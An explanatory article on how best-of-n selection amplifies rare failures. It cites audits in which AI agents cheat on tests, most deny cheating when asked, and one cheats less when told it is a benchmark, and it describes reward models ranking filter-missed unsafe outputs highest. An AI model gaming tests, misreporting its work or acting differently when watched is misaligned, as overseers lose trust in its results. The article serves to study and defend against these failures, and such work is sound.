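Selecting answers by test results alone can make rare cheating common among the returned answers. Suppose an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs and always passes the tests when it does. Cheats then make up under 5% of passing runs on an easy task, where honest runs pass 90% of the time, but 46% on a hard task, where honest runs pass only 5% of the time. A system that makes 16 runs at the hard task and returns a random passing one returns a cheat 36% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single run. Hard tasks, where the problem is worst, are also where people most want extra attempts.

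*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding them lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. The strictest warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still had passing runs that involved cheating.

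Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each, and reports that most models did not admit cheating when asked. The selector needs the record of what each run did, as well as its result.

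### When ranking favours what the filter missed

An obvious precaution is to remove unsafe candidates before ranking the rest. Wachi and colleagues show how this can fail in two stages:

1. *Contamination*: the safety filter wrongly accepts some unsafe outputs.
2. *Amplification*: the reward model ranks one of them above every safe candidate, so the system returns it.

*Safety hacking* occurs when the selected output passes the learned filter but violates the true safety standard. The term does not cover cases where the system returns nothing because no candidate passed.

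The outcome depends on how high the scores of safe and unsafe outputs reach. Let S(t) be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let U(t) be the same chance for an unsafe output. If a batch has no safe output above t but at least one unsafe output above it, the unsafe one wins. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least

$$\big(1-S(t)\big)^n-\big(1-S(t)-U(t)\big)^n$$

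Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score higher than any safe output can. S(t) is then zero at the top safe score, and the chance of returning an unsafe output is about 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. If another 0.1% of draws were safe outputs in the same score range, the chance at n = 100 would still be at least 57%.

More generally, safety hacking becomes certain as n grows if a rising series of thresholds $t_n$ satisfies

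$$n\,S(t_n)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\,U(t_n)\to\infty$$

Large batches almost always contain an unsafe output above the threshold and almost never contain a safe one. This can happen when the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution but vary more on the unsafe outputs that pass than on the safe ones, even if the average error of both models is tiny.

A better filter increases the number of draws needed before an unsafe output becomes likely, but it may not remove the risk. If 0.01% of draws are unsafe, accepted and top-scoring, it takes about 30,000 draws to reach a 95% chance of returning one. In practice, this increase helps a lot. The chance of returning an unsafe output can't exceed n times the share of draws that are unsafe and pass the filter, so at n = 16 this system would return one at most 0.16% of the time.

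Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. Of the outputs drawn, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe outputs and 1.0 on the unsafe ones that passed. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When both error distributions had a standard deviation of 0.2, safety hacking fell to zero by n = 32. A large n was dangerous only when unsafe outputs could score very high.

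The experiment with real models used answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Switching the reward model from Skywork to Beaver, while keeping the same answers and filter, reversed the effect of drawing more candidates. The table shows the share of returned answers that the classifier judged harmful and breaks down the result for 256 candidates by cause.

| Reward model | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | No safe candidate passed | A harmful answer outscored the safe ones |
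|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Drawing more candidates eliminated most cases in which there was no safe answer to choose, but ranking the candidates with Beaver more than cancelled that gain. With a second filter, ShieldGemma, the rate of unsafe answers chosen by Beaver also rose, but by less, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

This is good evidence that the choice of reward model can determine whether extra candidates help or harm. The increase was still far from the near-certainty in the simulation, and it came from one small, old model answering harmful requests. A classifier also decided which answers were harmful, so some may have been labelled harmful because of its errors. The theory covers independent candidates. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that tree search and other methods that steer towards high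 scores could make safety hacking worse.

### What capping the selection can repair

The pessimistic selection described earlier can limit amplification, and Wachi and colleagues apply a version of it to the candidates that pass the filter. If a share κ of accepted outputs is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

C is the factor by which selection changes an output's probability, averaged over the outputs the system returns. It is 1 when the system ignores the score. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is 11%, no matter how many candidates the system draws.

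That guarantee can be very loose. In the simulation it allows a rate of up to 34%, but the measured rate with the same settings stayed near 2%. A weak cap protects less, and at the weakest setting the rate reached 15% at n = 8,192.

Capping can't identify the unsafe outputs that the filter accepted. Even a random choice among accepted candidates returns an unsafe one with probability κ. Capping also weakens a ranking that reduces harmful answers. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the capped method returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n.

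### Similar candidates and human review

The options a person chooses among may differ only in wording, which would weaken a choice that developers often treat as a safeguard. If a manager receives five migration plans generated from the original prompt, there is a 33% chance that all five propose a live copy and a 74% chance that at least four do.

If five sampled plans all share a flaw, choosing among them cannot avoid it. Suppose that, across many companies' requests, 10% of plans overlook a legal limit on where customer data may be stored. If the plans err independently, all five will overlook the limit in one batch out of 100,000. If the model's default plan overlooks it for 10% of requests and all five plans follow the default, all five will overlook it in 10% of batches. The average plan is equally good in both cases, but sampling extra plans helps the company avoid the flaw only in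 the first.

Reviewers can use disagreements between plans to decide what to check, but similar plans have fewer disagreements. Reviewers may also mistake agreement for confirmation, although the VeriHarness tests showed that attempts often agree on a wrong value. A reviewer who has to read five ten-page plans also has less time to check each one. These problems probably make reviewers miss more flaws, but only experiments with reviewers could measure how many more.

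The engineer can reduce the problem by grouping the plans by strategy and showing the manager one or two from each group, with a note that 18 of the original 20 used a live copy. This would give the manager more information than five live-copy plans in different wording.

A prompt that makes candidates more varied may make rare bad plans more common as well as rare good ones. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary plans would permanently lose some records. A batch of 50 has a 5% chance of containing at least one such plan. If a new prompt raises the share to 1%, the chance rises to 39%. The dangerous plan may also use a strategy that the reviewers have never tried, which makes its fault harder to notice.

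Developers may want a model to concentrate on one answer when a request is harmful. If the right response is to refuse, a model that refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 is safer than one whose responses vary widely. Methods for increasing variety therefore suit tasks with several acceptable answers, and a system should decide whether to refuse before it applies these methods.

### Checks before relying on selection

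Testers should audit the outputs the selector returns as well as typical ones. In the earlier example with a 1% share of top-scoring unsafe outputs, a check of typical outputs could find the filter 99% accurate, while the full system returned something unsafe 63% of the time at n = 100. Grading the returned output and a random accepted candidate for each request helps locate the problem. If both are unsafe equally often, the filter needs work. If the returned outputs are unsafe more often, the ranking is increasing the risk. Finding no unsafe outputs in an audit of 300 returned ones suggests an unsafe rate below about 1%, which may not be low enough for an agent that can delete data.

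Developers have to audit the system at the n it will use in practice, and they should repeat the audit whenever they raise n or change the reward model or filter. They can use one large graded pool to estimate the rate at any n up to the number of candidates in the pool, but not at a larger n. The earlier formula for tuning n works for this if they replace each candidate's grade with 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

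Test conditions should also resemble real use. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. An audit that looks like a test may therefore find less cheating than users will encounter.

Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human reviewers and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and builds tasks with planted shortcuts so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. A team can test its own reviewers in a similar way by adding a few candidates with known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

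The selector and the reviewer both need to be able to reject every candidate. An automatic filter that returns nothing only when every candidate fails gets weaker as n grows. With ShieldGemma, the system returned nothing for 14.2% of requests with one candidate, but for only 1.3% with 256. If a filter rejects 255 candidates and passes one, it may well have passed that one by mistake, so it is safer to return nothing when too small a share passes.

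A reviewer should be able to reject the whole batch of plans without proposing an alternative. For example, if none of the plans for a database migration explains how to restore the old database after a failed switch, the reviewer should reject them all, even if one scores much higher than the rest.
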